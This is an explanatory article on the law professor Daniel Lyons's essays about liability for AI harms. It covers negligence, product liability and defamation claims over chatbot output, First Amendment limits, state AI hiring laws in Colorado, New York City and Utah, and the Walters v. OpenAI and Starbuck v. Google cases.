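# Daniel Lyons on liability for harms caused by AI systems

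## Who is Daniel Lyons, and what has he written about liability for AI harms?

Daniel Lyons is an American law professor who works on telecommunications and internet regulation. In a handful of short essays from 2025 and 2026, he discusses who should pay when an AI system causes harm. He argues, roughly, that the United States already has most of the law it needs. In his view, legislatures should not write a separate liability code for AI, and courts should hold companies that use it to the same rules on discrimination, fraud and negligence as everyone else. He also argues that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, limits what courts may do when the alleged harm comes from a chatbot's words.

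Boston College Law School lists Daniel Lyons as a professor, its Associate Dean of Academic Affairs and Dean's Distinguished Scholar. He studied at Harvard College and Harvard Law School, clerked for Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall on the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, and practised law in Los Angeles before joining the faculty. He has testified before Congress and state legislatures, and has taken part in many proceedings at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates American telecommunications. He is also a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington. He focuses there on telecommunications and internet regulation, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *Daniel Lyons* page. According to the Federalist Society's *Daniel Lyons* page, he has written over 250 blog posts for AEI,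 on subjects from net neutrality to generative AI. Only a small part of that work concerns liability for AI harms.

In his essays on AI, Lyons takes the same approach as in his older work. He starts from general law, looks for the harm, and is slow to write rules for a particular technology. In a long-running dispute over zero-rating, the practice by which a mobile carrier exempts some content from a customer's data limit, net neutrality groups wanted the FCC to impose a ban. BC Law Magazine reported that Lyons thought a ban would do consumers a disservice and preferred to judge the plans case by case. Zero-rating "is primarily a competition law issue", he said in the magazine's *Scholar's Ideas Figure Prominently in EU Report*, and regulators should look at it through antitrust law. The title of his 2015 paper on how networks connect to one another, *Regulating Interconnection (Lightly!)*,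 suggests a similar preference for restraint.

### The essays

Lyons makes most of his argument in three pieces for AEI. Each is under a thousand words, so they state positions and cite cases without working through many objections.

In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, published on September 18, 2025, Lyons argued that the law should treat a harm the same way whether a person or a machine caused it. He also argued that extra penalties for using AI will deter its adoption and favour large firms over small ones. Senator Ted Cruz had renewed his call for a federal moratorium on state AI laws that week, and Colorado and New York City had already adopted laws of the kind Lyons objects to.

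The second essay, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, published on March 18, 2026, argues that many chatbot outputs are protected speech, even when nobody can identify a human speaker. The first court to face the question had said it was "not prepared" to call a language model's output speech, and the case then settled, leaving the question open. On March 26, Lyons published *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, which argues that people can still sue over unprotected speech such as defamation, and that governments can still regulate chatbots in ways that do not depend on the message, but that nobody may use tort law to punish a message indirectly.

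The September essay presents existing law as adequate redress for people harmed by AI. The two March essays would limit how far existing law can reach when the harm comes through words. How these positions fit together isn't obvious, and readers have to work it out themselves, since the September essay never mentions the First Amendment and the March essays never mention Colorado.

Two later pieces address the subject indirectly. On May 8, 2026, in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons opposed a reported plan for the federal government to approve new AI models before release. He preferred litigation after the fact, which holds companies accountable for harms and gradually shows an industry which practices cause injury. On September 9, 2026, in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, he called for a fresh look at the Supreme Court's 2002 *Ashcroft*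 decision, which had struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images of that kind. The second piece concerns criminal law more than liability, but it shows that he thinks AI can be a reason to revisit a free-speech precedent.

### Three ways to sue over a false answer

In a hypothetical case, a tenant asks a chatbot about a new neighbor, and the chatbot answers that he served two years in prison for burglary. The neighbor has no criminal record. The chatbot made the story up, an error engineers call a hallucination. The tenant tells the landlord, then confronts the neighbor on the stairs, and the neighbor breaks a wrist in the scuffle.

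If the neighbour sues the company behind the chatbot, he will sue in tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Most American tort law is common law, which judges develop case by case, rather than statutes, which legislatures pass. Its purposes are to compensate victims and deter harm. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report on harms from AI agents, Haykel (2025) calls tort law the "stick" among the available policies.

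The most general tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed care. The neighbour would have to show that the developer (the company that built the system) owed him this duty, failed to meet it, and thereby caused his injury. The company could dispute each point. For example, it could argue that it tested its chatbot for invented crimes as thoroughly as anyone could, or that the tenant, rather than the chatbot, broke the wrist. Negligence depends on the company's conduct, so a developer that took reasonable care is not liable, however wrong the chatbot's answer was.

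Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, finds product liability one of the most promising approaches to AI harms because it focuses on defects in AI products themselves. If a kettle leaves the factory with a cracked handle and scalds its buyer, the buyer can often recover from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. Lawyers call this strict liability. The cracked handle is an error in making one unit, while a design defect is a flaw in the plan for all of them. Complaints about chatbots will nearly always be about design. The neighbour might say that the developer built a system that answers questions about named people's criminal records without looking anything up. Product liability has less of an advantage over negligence in design cases, because many courts judge a design by whether the maker had a reasonable and safer alternative, which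 is close to judging whether the maker was careful.

Plaintiffs often bring both claims at once. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, Tone (2026) describes two foragers who in 1988 cooked and ate mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* identified as safe, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, claiming that the book was a defective product and that the publisher had negligently failed to verify it. The Ninth Circuit rejected both claims in *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), refusing to treat the ideas in a book as a product and finding that the publisher had no duty to check them.

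Defamation fits the neighbour's complaint best. He must prove that the defendant, with the required fault, communicated a false statement of fact about him to a third person, and that the statement injured his reputation. The burglary story is a statement of fact, whereas "he seems shifty" would be opinion. The tenant is the third person. If the chatbot had told the story only to the neighbour, he would have no claim.

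The remaining element is fault, and the standard depends on who is suing. A private person usually has to show at least negligence. If the neighbour were a senator or a film star, he would have to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This is hard to prove when the statement came from a chatbot, since no employee knew what it was going to tell the tenant. Lyons notes in a parenthesis that there may be further questions about who the speaker is and whether that person is legally at fault. *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* (Jamison and Chelle, 2026) reports that in *Walters v. OpenAI* a Georgia court rejected a claim over false chatbot output partly for lack of actual malice. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck against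 Google, which relies on an unusual theory of how to prove actual malice.

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

The First Amendment restrains the government, but it can also apply when one private party sues another. The neighbour is asking a court to enforce state law by making a company pay for what its chatbot said, and American courts treat that order as an act of the state.

Lyons lists defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity as speech that the First Amendment does not protect. Even so, the First Amendment limits defamation claims through the actual malice rule. The Supreme Court established that rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), after an Alabama official had won a large libel verdict against the newspaper.

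For other speech, the outcome depends largely on whether the rule is content-based, meaning that it applies because of a message's content. If a state forbade chatbots to make any statement, true or false, about a person's criminal record, a court would apply strict scrutiny. The state would have to prove that the rule served a compelling interest and was the least restrictive means of doing so, and few rules pass this test. Even if protecting people from false accusations is a compelling interest, this rule would probably fail because the state could have penalised only false statements.

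Now suppose that the state limited how long a chatbot company may store the tenant's questions. That rule may make a chatbot costlier to run, but it applies whatever the chatbot says, so a court would use intermediate scrutiny, the easier test for content-neutral rules that burden speech. The interest need only be important. The rule must be narrowly tailored, which here means that it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, and it must leave open other adequate ways to communicate. Lyons expects privacy requirements, disclosure mandates and content-neutral age checks to get this treatment, and thinks well-designed ones have a real chance. His example is *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a law banning the platform unless it cut its American operations loose from Chinese control, on the ground that a foreign adversary should not collect sensitive data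 about Americans. (He writes that "the plaintiff" must show the government interest. When someone challenges a statute, that burden falls on the government.)

Cases are harder when the legal claim does not mention speech. In *Snyder v. Phelps*, the Supreme Court protected people who had picketed military funerals with anti-gay messages. The claim against them was intentional infliction of emotional distress, a tort that can also cover conduct involving no speech. Lyons takes from the case that strict scrutiny typically applies whenever a court cannot decide a claim without referring to the content of the speech, however the plaintiff labels the claim. He applies this principle to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over her teenage son's suicide.

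The choice of claim therefore matters for the man on the stairs. His defamation suit concerns unprotected speech. If the burglary story had been true, and he had sued in negligence because the chatbot had alarmed an excitable tenant, his case would rest on harm caused by true words. On Lyons's account, it would then face the test that few claims pass.

### What "existing law" covers

Lyons opposes AI-specific liability rules, meaning legal duties or penalties that apply because someone used AI and would not apply to the same conduct without it. In the September 2025 essay, he proposes instead to apply existing principles on "discrimination, fraud, or negligence" to people and machines alike. Much of that law comes from legislatures, so his position is not simply a preference for common law over legislation.

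In the apartment building example, the landlord might buy AI software to screen applicants, which would make the landlord a deployer, a business that uses an AI system in its own decisions. If the software turned the neighbour down because of his race, judge-made tort law would give him little help. His protection would come from the Fair Housing Act, a federal statute of 1968, which he could invoke whether the landlord relied on software or on a prejudiced person. If the chatbot's developer had advertised it as a source of verified criminal records, state consumer-protection statutes against deceptive practices would apply, and the tenant might have a claim of her own.

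Lyons has this kind of law in mind when he praises the Massachusetts Attorney General for an advisory on how the state's consumer-protection, anti-discrimination and data-security laws apply to AI. He also approves of a Utah statute under which a company cannot defend a consumer-protection violation by blaming its AI. The statute also requires companies to disclose their use of generative AI when they deal with consumers, a duty that exists only because of AI. He therefore objects to heavier legal exposure for choosing AI over some other tool, not to every rule that mentions AI.

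Old statutes have been used this way before. Jamison and Chelle cite *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, a federal employment discrimination case about an AI-driven hiring system that screened out older applicants, and they read it as showing that employers remain responsible. But the case settled, so it doesn't bind later courts.

The May 2026 essay leans further towards the common law, since Lyons hopes lawsuits will build up industry standards one injury at a time. He still leaves room for new statutes. If AI exposes a class of decisions that the law protects badly, Lyons writes, "the fault is with the law", and repairing the law for everyone through legislation would be consistent with this view. A statute that entitled every rejected tenant to an explanation would meet his standard, but not one that covered only tenants rejected by software.

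## Why does Lyons oppose liability rules written only for AI?

Lyons thinks liability law should address the harm, and that AI-specific rules regulate the tool instead. In the September 2025 essay, he gives the example of a job applicant rejected because of his race. The applicant "suffers the same harm" whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a badly designed algorithm. Discrimination law already covers that harm, so Lyons sees no need for a second body of law that applies only to the algorithm.

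He also predicts that AI-specific rules will make companies avoid AI for fear of lawsuits. Because Colorado aimed its law at "high risk" decisions such as hiring, lending and health care, he expects companies to hold back where he thinks AI could help most. Engineers can test, audit and correct an algorithm, which is much harder to do with a supervisor's implicit bias, but a law that scares employers away from algorithms leaves hiring decisions to supervisors. Lyons also predicts that a few big firms would come to dominate, because they can afford testing, audits, lawyers and insurance that start-ups and nonprofits often cannot. He gives no figures for either prediction.

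### The rejected applicant

Suppose the applicant is Black, lives in Denver, and applied to a hotel with 200 employees that uses software to rank applications. His main claim under ordinary law comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal statute on employment discrimination. He files a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which administers the statute, and can then sue the hotel himself.

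If the applicant alleges disparate treatment, he must prove that the hotel rejected him because of his race. A supervisor's incriminating emails could prove that, but software has no motives. Unless someone at the hotel set it up to exclude Black applicants, he would instead allege disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking practice rejects one group at a higher rate. He has to identify the practice and show the disparity, usually with statistics. The hotel must then prove that its ranking is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, he can win by showing that the hotel refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

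The hotel's carefulness is no defence to a disparate-impact claim, so ordinary law is stricter than negligence in this respect. Lyons is right that the harm is the same whichever of his three causes produced it, but the law he relies on gives different remedies depending on the cause. Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, so an applicant screened out by a spreadsheet can win the job or back pay, but nothing for his distress. In April 2025 President Trump also ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, which leaves more of it to private plaintiffs and the states.

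Under the Colorado AI Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the applicant could not have sued. The state attorney general would have brought the case, and would have had to prove that the hotel failed to use reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, so it took its idea of discrimination from existing law. It added requirements for a risk-management programme and an annual impact assessment. The hotel also had to tell applicants in advance that it was using the system, and give rejected applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

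If the hotel had done everything the act required, a court would have presumed that it used reasonable care. The attorney general could still win by rebutting this presumption with evidence of carelessness, such as proof that managers had ignored a racial gap found by the hotel's own assessment. Lyons complains that compliance earned "only" this presumption, and he is right that a company could pay for the whole programme and still lose. In an ordinary negligence case, though, obeying the relevant statutes is usually just one piece of evidence of care, so the presumption gave the hotel more than general law would have. The presumption applied only in the attorney general's cases, so it would not have helped the hotel against the applicant's own Title VII suit.

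### Checking the essay against the statutes

Lyons's deterrence argument depends on litigation risk, but neither of the laws he criticises gives private plaintiffs a new right to sue. Colorado's law gave the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce it and ruled out private suits. Penalties ran up to $20,000 per violation, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*, but a company had a defence if it found and fixed the problem through its own testing or review while following a recognised risk framework. New York City's lawyers enforce the city's *Local Law 144 of 2021*. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law preserves any right candidates already have to sue but doesn't create a new one. Title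 VII, by contrast, allows rejected applicants to sue. The AI-specific laws mainly added compliance work, so Lyons's point about cost fits them better than his point about lawsuits.

New York's law is barely a liability regime. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it each year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the most-selected group. In the city's example, a tool advances 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), for an impact ratio of 0.84. Under the EEOC's rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. The city sets no threshold, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 could publish it and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

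Lyons also writes that these laws are "inspired by" the European Union's AI Act. That is plausible for Colorado, whose act took a similar risk-based approach, according to Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Legislature Passes New AI Regulation*. It doesn't fit the dates for New York City, whose law began as a 2020 bill, before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The city council passed an amended version that November, almost three years before the European act became law. The city's rules tie the audit calculations to the EEOC's 1978 guidelines.

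The essay doesn't mention Colorado's exemption for small firms. Deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees didn't need a risk-management programme, an impact assessment or a public website statement, provided that they didn't train the system on their own data and met some other conditions. They still owed reasonable care and had to notify applicants and explain rejections. Developers got no such exemption, so Lyons's worry about start-ups still applies to a five-person company that builds hiring software, but is weaker for one that buys it.

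### What happened to the Colorado act

The Colorado AI Act never took effect. By the time Lyons wrote, legislators had postponed it from February to June 2026. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. On April 27, 2026, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing it, as McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* reports. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

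The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the special duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes. The hotel must post a notice that it uses automated decision-making technology. If the technology materially influences a rejection, the hotel has thirty days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the hotel sixty days to fix the violation.

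The new law leaves liability to existing discrimination statutes, much as Lyons wanted. The applicant can sue both the hotel and the software's developer under those statutes, and a court divides fault between them. The developer is liable only for uses that it intended, marketed or contracted for. Using the technology does not excuse breaking other laws, a rule close to the Utah provision that Lyons praised.

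Some of the new law's rules still depend on which tool is used. The law exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and involve no machine learning, so a hotel that ranked applicants with a faulty spreadsheet of that kind would owe them no notice. It also voids contract terms that shift a developer's or deployer's liability for its own discrimination onto the other, but only for automated decisions. The law drops the exemption for small deployers. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that it applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. Small firms' duties are lighter than under the old act, but no longer lighter than those of large firms.

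### Utah and Massachusetts

Lyons's preferred models are less neutral between tools than his argument suggests. One example is Utah's duty to disclose generative AI, which the state narrowed in March 2025, six months before he wrote (Gluck 2025, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*). According to BillTrack50's summary, a company must now disclose its use of generative AI when a consumer directly asks, and must do so prominently in high-risk dealings in fields such as health care, law and finance. Breaking the rule violates the state's consumer-protection statute (Utah Legislature 2025, *Utah Code*). This is an AI-specific liability rule by any ordinary definition, though an easy one to obey. Utah passed a separate law for mental-health chatbots in the same session.

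Massachusetts's approach fits his argument better than Colorado's. The Massachusetts Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Advisory* creates no new duties and applies existing laws to AI. Consumers can sue under the consumer-protection law, and rejected applicants can sue under the anti-discrimination law, so companies face more potential plaintiffs than they did under Colorado's act.

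### Evidence on deterrence and cost

Since Colorado's act never operated, the best evidence comes from New York, where enforcement began in July 2023. Some of it supports Lyons. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. The article covers particular employers and doesn't measure how common this reaction was.

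For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These low numbers do not prove widespread violation, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it above every other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet that test. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website has given up the software, as Lyons would predict, or still uses it and has decided that the law doesn't apply.

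The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also placed test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. In June 2025, the department's commissioner had told the city council that it had received few complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and had received no new money for enforcement (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Because most of the test calls never reached the department, the low number of complaints is weak evidence of how employers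 behave.

New York City hardly enforces its law, so the law can't have created much litigation risk. Any employers who gave up their tools were probably reacting to the cost of an audit or to the prospect of publishing one. But supporters of such laws can't cite New York as a success either.

Nobody seems to have good numbers on costs or market concentration. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado has published no numerical estimate of its new rules' cost to businesses. Lyons's claim that such laws favour big firms is economically reasonable, since an audit costs a small firm more per applicant, but it remains a prediction.

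### Three replies to Lyons

Existing law does little for someone who doesn't know he has a claim. The Denver applicant gets a rejection email and doesn't know that software ranked him, let alone how it ranked other Black applicants. Lyons could answer that people rejected by a human supervisor rarely learn the reason either, and that a right to an explanation should cover everyone. That answer would be consistent, but no such general right exists, and neither of his two models includes one. Utah's duty covers AI that talks to consumers, and the applicant never talked to the ranking software.

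The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires an employer or lender that rejects someone because of a credit report to tell that person why. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) likens Colorado's new notices to this requirement. The 1970 act requires notice because the person can't see the report being used, which is also true of a ranking algorithm. Few people would say the act treats credit reports as inherently suspect.

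Opacity also makes a case harder to prove. Even if the applicant learns about the software, he needs its selection rates by race, and the hotel may never have calculated them. Lyons answers that algorithms are easier to examine than people. This is a good point, and a thousand recorded scores may be better evidence than one supervisor's memory, but someone has to run the test. An employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to test its software and also a reason not to, because bad results would help the plaintiff. New York's rule requires the audit either way. Lyons treats the ability to audit AI as an advantage, yet he objects to a law that makes employers do it. He could reply that employers should audit every hiring method, human or not, though that would cost far more than the rule he opposes.

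The third reply is that liability may need to be paired with regulation, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in September 2026. Lawsuits come after the injury, and many injuries are too small or too scattered for anyone to sue over. Haykel's report for Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that AI agents, which pursue goals autonomously in unpredictable settings, pose risks more starkly than ordinary software ever did. If so, Lyons's comparison with a spreadsheet works for a ranking tool but less well for an agent that runs a company's whole hiring process.

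Lyons's answer, from May 2026, is that litigation gradually teaches an industry what to avoid. LawAI, a legal research institute, lends him some support by arguing that liability works even when people disagree about how likely a risk is. The same piece responds to the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise to apply liability to AI consistently. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that uneven enforcement could fall hardest on small firms, a worry Lyons shares. But a judge who can't follow an expert on machine learning will struggle just as much when the claim is ordinary negligence. Regulators also have limited funding. Colorado gave its department of law $46,190 for the year to implement the state's new law, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post.

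### The AI LEAD Act

Lyons's distinction is harder to apply to the AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, than to the Colorado act. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill later in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court on familiar product liability grounds: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and selling a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Deployers could also be liable, for instance if they substantially modify a system or deliberately misuse it.

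Much of the bill should appeal to Lyons. It applies old principles after someone has been hurt and requires no annual audits or impact assessments. Its main purpose is to settle whether an AI system counts as a product, which is unclear in existing law because courts have long disagreed about software in general. That arguably fills a gap in the law, and Lyons accepts laws that do so.

However, it would close the gap only for AI, so the law could still treat the same harm differently depending on the software that caused it, as in the example of the applicant and the spreadsheet. Suppose two companies sell programs that calculate drug doses, one using machine learning and the other using fixed formulas. Both programs make the same error and injure a patient. The first company would face a federal product-liability claim, but the second might persuade a state court that its program isn't a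 product.

Lyons published his essay before the senators introduced the bill, so his answer has to be inferred. He could accept nearly everything in the bill except its definition of what it covers, and say that Congress should either treat all software as a product or leave the question to the courts. That answer is consistent, but Congress would have to take on the whole software industry to help people injured by AI systems, and a bill that broad would be much harder to pass. Someone who cares mainly about compensation might accept the narrower bill now and extend it later. Lyons would have to show that treating AI differently from other software does more harm in the meantime than leaving those people to the existing case law, and the September essay offers no evidence on that.

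## Can someone defamed by a chatbot sue under existing law?

Lyons thinks so, although he argues in the essay of March 18, 2026, that much of what chatbots produce is protected speech. That protection affects what a plaintiff has to prove.

### Why Lyons treats chatbot output as speech

Lyons begins by pointing out that it takes little to qualify for First Amendment protection. Courts have protected recipes, instruction manuals and prescription drug prices. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit federal appeals court treated computer code as speech because people can read and learn from it, even though its main purpose is to run a machine. Courts even protect wordless conduct, such as burning a flag or wearing an armband, if it conveys a particular message that onlookers are likely to understand. Lyons thinks it would be strange to protect the armband but not a paragraph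 of English that answers someone's question.

Many people will object that freedom of speech belongs to people with something to say. A language model generates plausible text, and its developer doesn't know what a given reply will contain or intend to say it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), asking whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform leaves content moderation to an AI tool.

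Lyons replies that courts have never required a human author. He thinks the question is whether the output communicates something. He suggests possible authors, such as the user who writes the prompt or the developer who chooses the training material, but calls the search for one a "misguided side quest". The First Amendment protects corporations and anonymous writers. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court protected violent video games, in which the action on screen depends partly on the player.

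These precedents prove less than he needs, because they show that a speaker can be hard to identify but don't show that speech can have no speaker at all. A corporation's press release has an employee behind it, an anonymous pamphlet has an author, and people wrote the lines for the characters in the video games.

His argument based on listeners' rights is stronger. The First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court relied on that right, rather than the writer's rights, when it sided with Americans who wanted communist propaganda from abroad. If a government stops a chatbot from answering a patient's question about her diagnosis, she loses information she asked for, whether or not the chatbot counts as a speaker. But a listener has much less interest in false information. The tenant in the earlier example gained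 nothing from reading about a burglary that never happened.

### What Lyons leaves open

In his March 26 essay, Lyons allows defamation claims but leaves open who the speaker is and whether that speaker is at fault. His earlier March essay narrows this remedy by treating chatbot output as speech, which makes fault harder to prove. The usual fault requirements for defamation then apply, including the actual malice rule, which exists to protect speech. If the output were not speech, a state could arguably make developers pay for every false accusation, however careful they had been.

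American judges have said little about who counts as the speaker when a chatbot defames someone. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the judge asked what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, which takes for granted that OpenAI was the publisher. In *Starbuck v. Google*, Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge didn't have to decide whether it can.

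A developer might also invoke Section 230, a provision of a 1996 federal statute that shields online services from liability for what others post. If a customer posts a libel on a review site, the victim can sue the customer but not the site. The shield doesn't cover content that the service helped to create, and a chatbot's inventions seem to be such content. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the provision as a congressman, told the Washington Post that it will not be a defence when ChatGPT creates the content, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). The law professor Eugene Volokh adds that immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue, since nobody else wrote the libel. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) argued for immunity, which is a minority view. The case for immunity is stronger when a chatbot accurately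 repeats a libel from somebody's website, but the plaintiffs discussed below complain mostly of inventions. Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's suit, which suggests that its lawyers doubted the defence. Lyons doesn't seem to have stated a view.

### Walters v. OpenAI

*Walters* is the best American example of how a court handles fault, because the judge ruled after seeing evidence. Lyons doesn't name the case in any of his three essays and doesn't seem to have discussed it elsewhere.

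In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a complaint in a real lawsuit and asked for a summary. The lawsuit involved the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose board he sat on. ChatGPT responded that it could not open the link or use the internet, and that it had no information from the period when the complaint was filed. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary of a complaint that did not exist, in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl knew within ninety minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

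Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. The court refused to dismiss the suit in January 2024, but on May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ended the case without a trial. She gave three reasons, each enough to defeat the claim on its own.

She held that the output had no defamatory meaning because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as a statement of "actual facts". Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that she relied partly on ChatGPT's warning that it had no internet access. Riehl had also seen repeated disclaimers, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes makes things up.

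Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done and how OpenAI fell short, and he had none. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer argued instead that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, since OpenAI would have to pay for every mistake no matter how much care it took. Walters was also a public figure, who by his own account had 1.2 million listeners for each fifteen-minute segment of his show, so he had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert called its efforts against errors "industry-leading", and Walters offered nothing to rebut this. He also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this reply would probably be false.

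Her last ground was that Walters could not recover damages. He conceded at his deposition that he had suffered none, and he couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman says he thinks the case was so weak that it teaches little, but he still finds implications that should worry future plaintiffs. If standard disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, nobody will win one. He adds that OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, so it will nearly always meet it, while smaller developers may not. Lyons objects to AI-specific rules because they favour big firms, but on Goldman's reading ordinary negligence law could favour them too.

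The ruling on disclaimers may become less persuasive over time. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, argues that as people come to trust AI and build it into their work, judges will find it harder to assume that users don't read its output as fact. Riehl was also an unusually suspicious reader. The tenant who confronted her neighbour on the stairs evidently believed what she had read, whether or not it came with a disclaimer.

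### Once the company knows

When Walters sued, Volokh thought such claims were viable in principle but this one would be hard to maintain, according to Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here*. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), he argues that a developer could be liable after being notified that its chatbot is making a false statement. Suppose the neighbour sends the developer proof that he has no criminal record, and the chatbot keeps describing him as a burglar. The developer now knows the statement is false. If it does nothing, a court could find actual malice, even if the neighbour were a senator.

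Goldman reads Cason's opinion as implying that a company cannot have actual malice if it takes steps against hallucination. On that reading, the developer could ignore the neighbour's letter and rely on its general precautions. But Walters had not sent such a letter, so the ruling is weak authority for a case where someone has. General precautions also seem a poor defence for a developer that knows about a specific falsehood.

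A New York University law clinic argued in a brief in *Walters* that if fault depends on whether an employee was monitoring the chatbot in real time, people will have no remedy even when the chatbot repeats the same accusation and the company knows about it. NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* is equally critical of Walters's own theory, under which companies could hardly offer generative AI. Liability after notice falls between these positions. It also fits Lyons's approach because it applies an old rule about knowledge and requires no new statute.

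Developers can act on a complaint, though the tools may be crude. Browning's survey of real cases in *Libel by Chatbot?* (2026) opens with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. By late 2024, ChatGPT was cutting off its replies when they reached his name. That protected Hood but also blocked true information about him and every other Brian Hood, so a listener with Lyons's concerns would have grounds to object.

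### Starbuck and Keene

Two suits against Google now test the argument from notice. The activist Robby Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was producing falsehoods about him. He complained again in February 2024 and sent letters that reached Google's legal department in July and August 2025. He is suing over 22 later outputs, from August 14 to October 17, 2025. They include invented accusations of rape and, on four days, a claim that he was involved in the January 6 riot at the Capitol.

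On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, rejecting Google's comparison with *Walters*. In that case, Cason had seen evidence about the disclaimers and the reader, whereas Adams had only a complaint that mentioned no disclaimer. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that the reader believed the statement. Starbuck, unlike Walters, alleged that he had warned the company beforehand.

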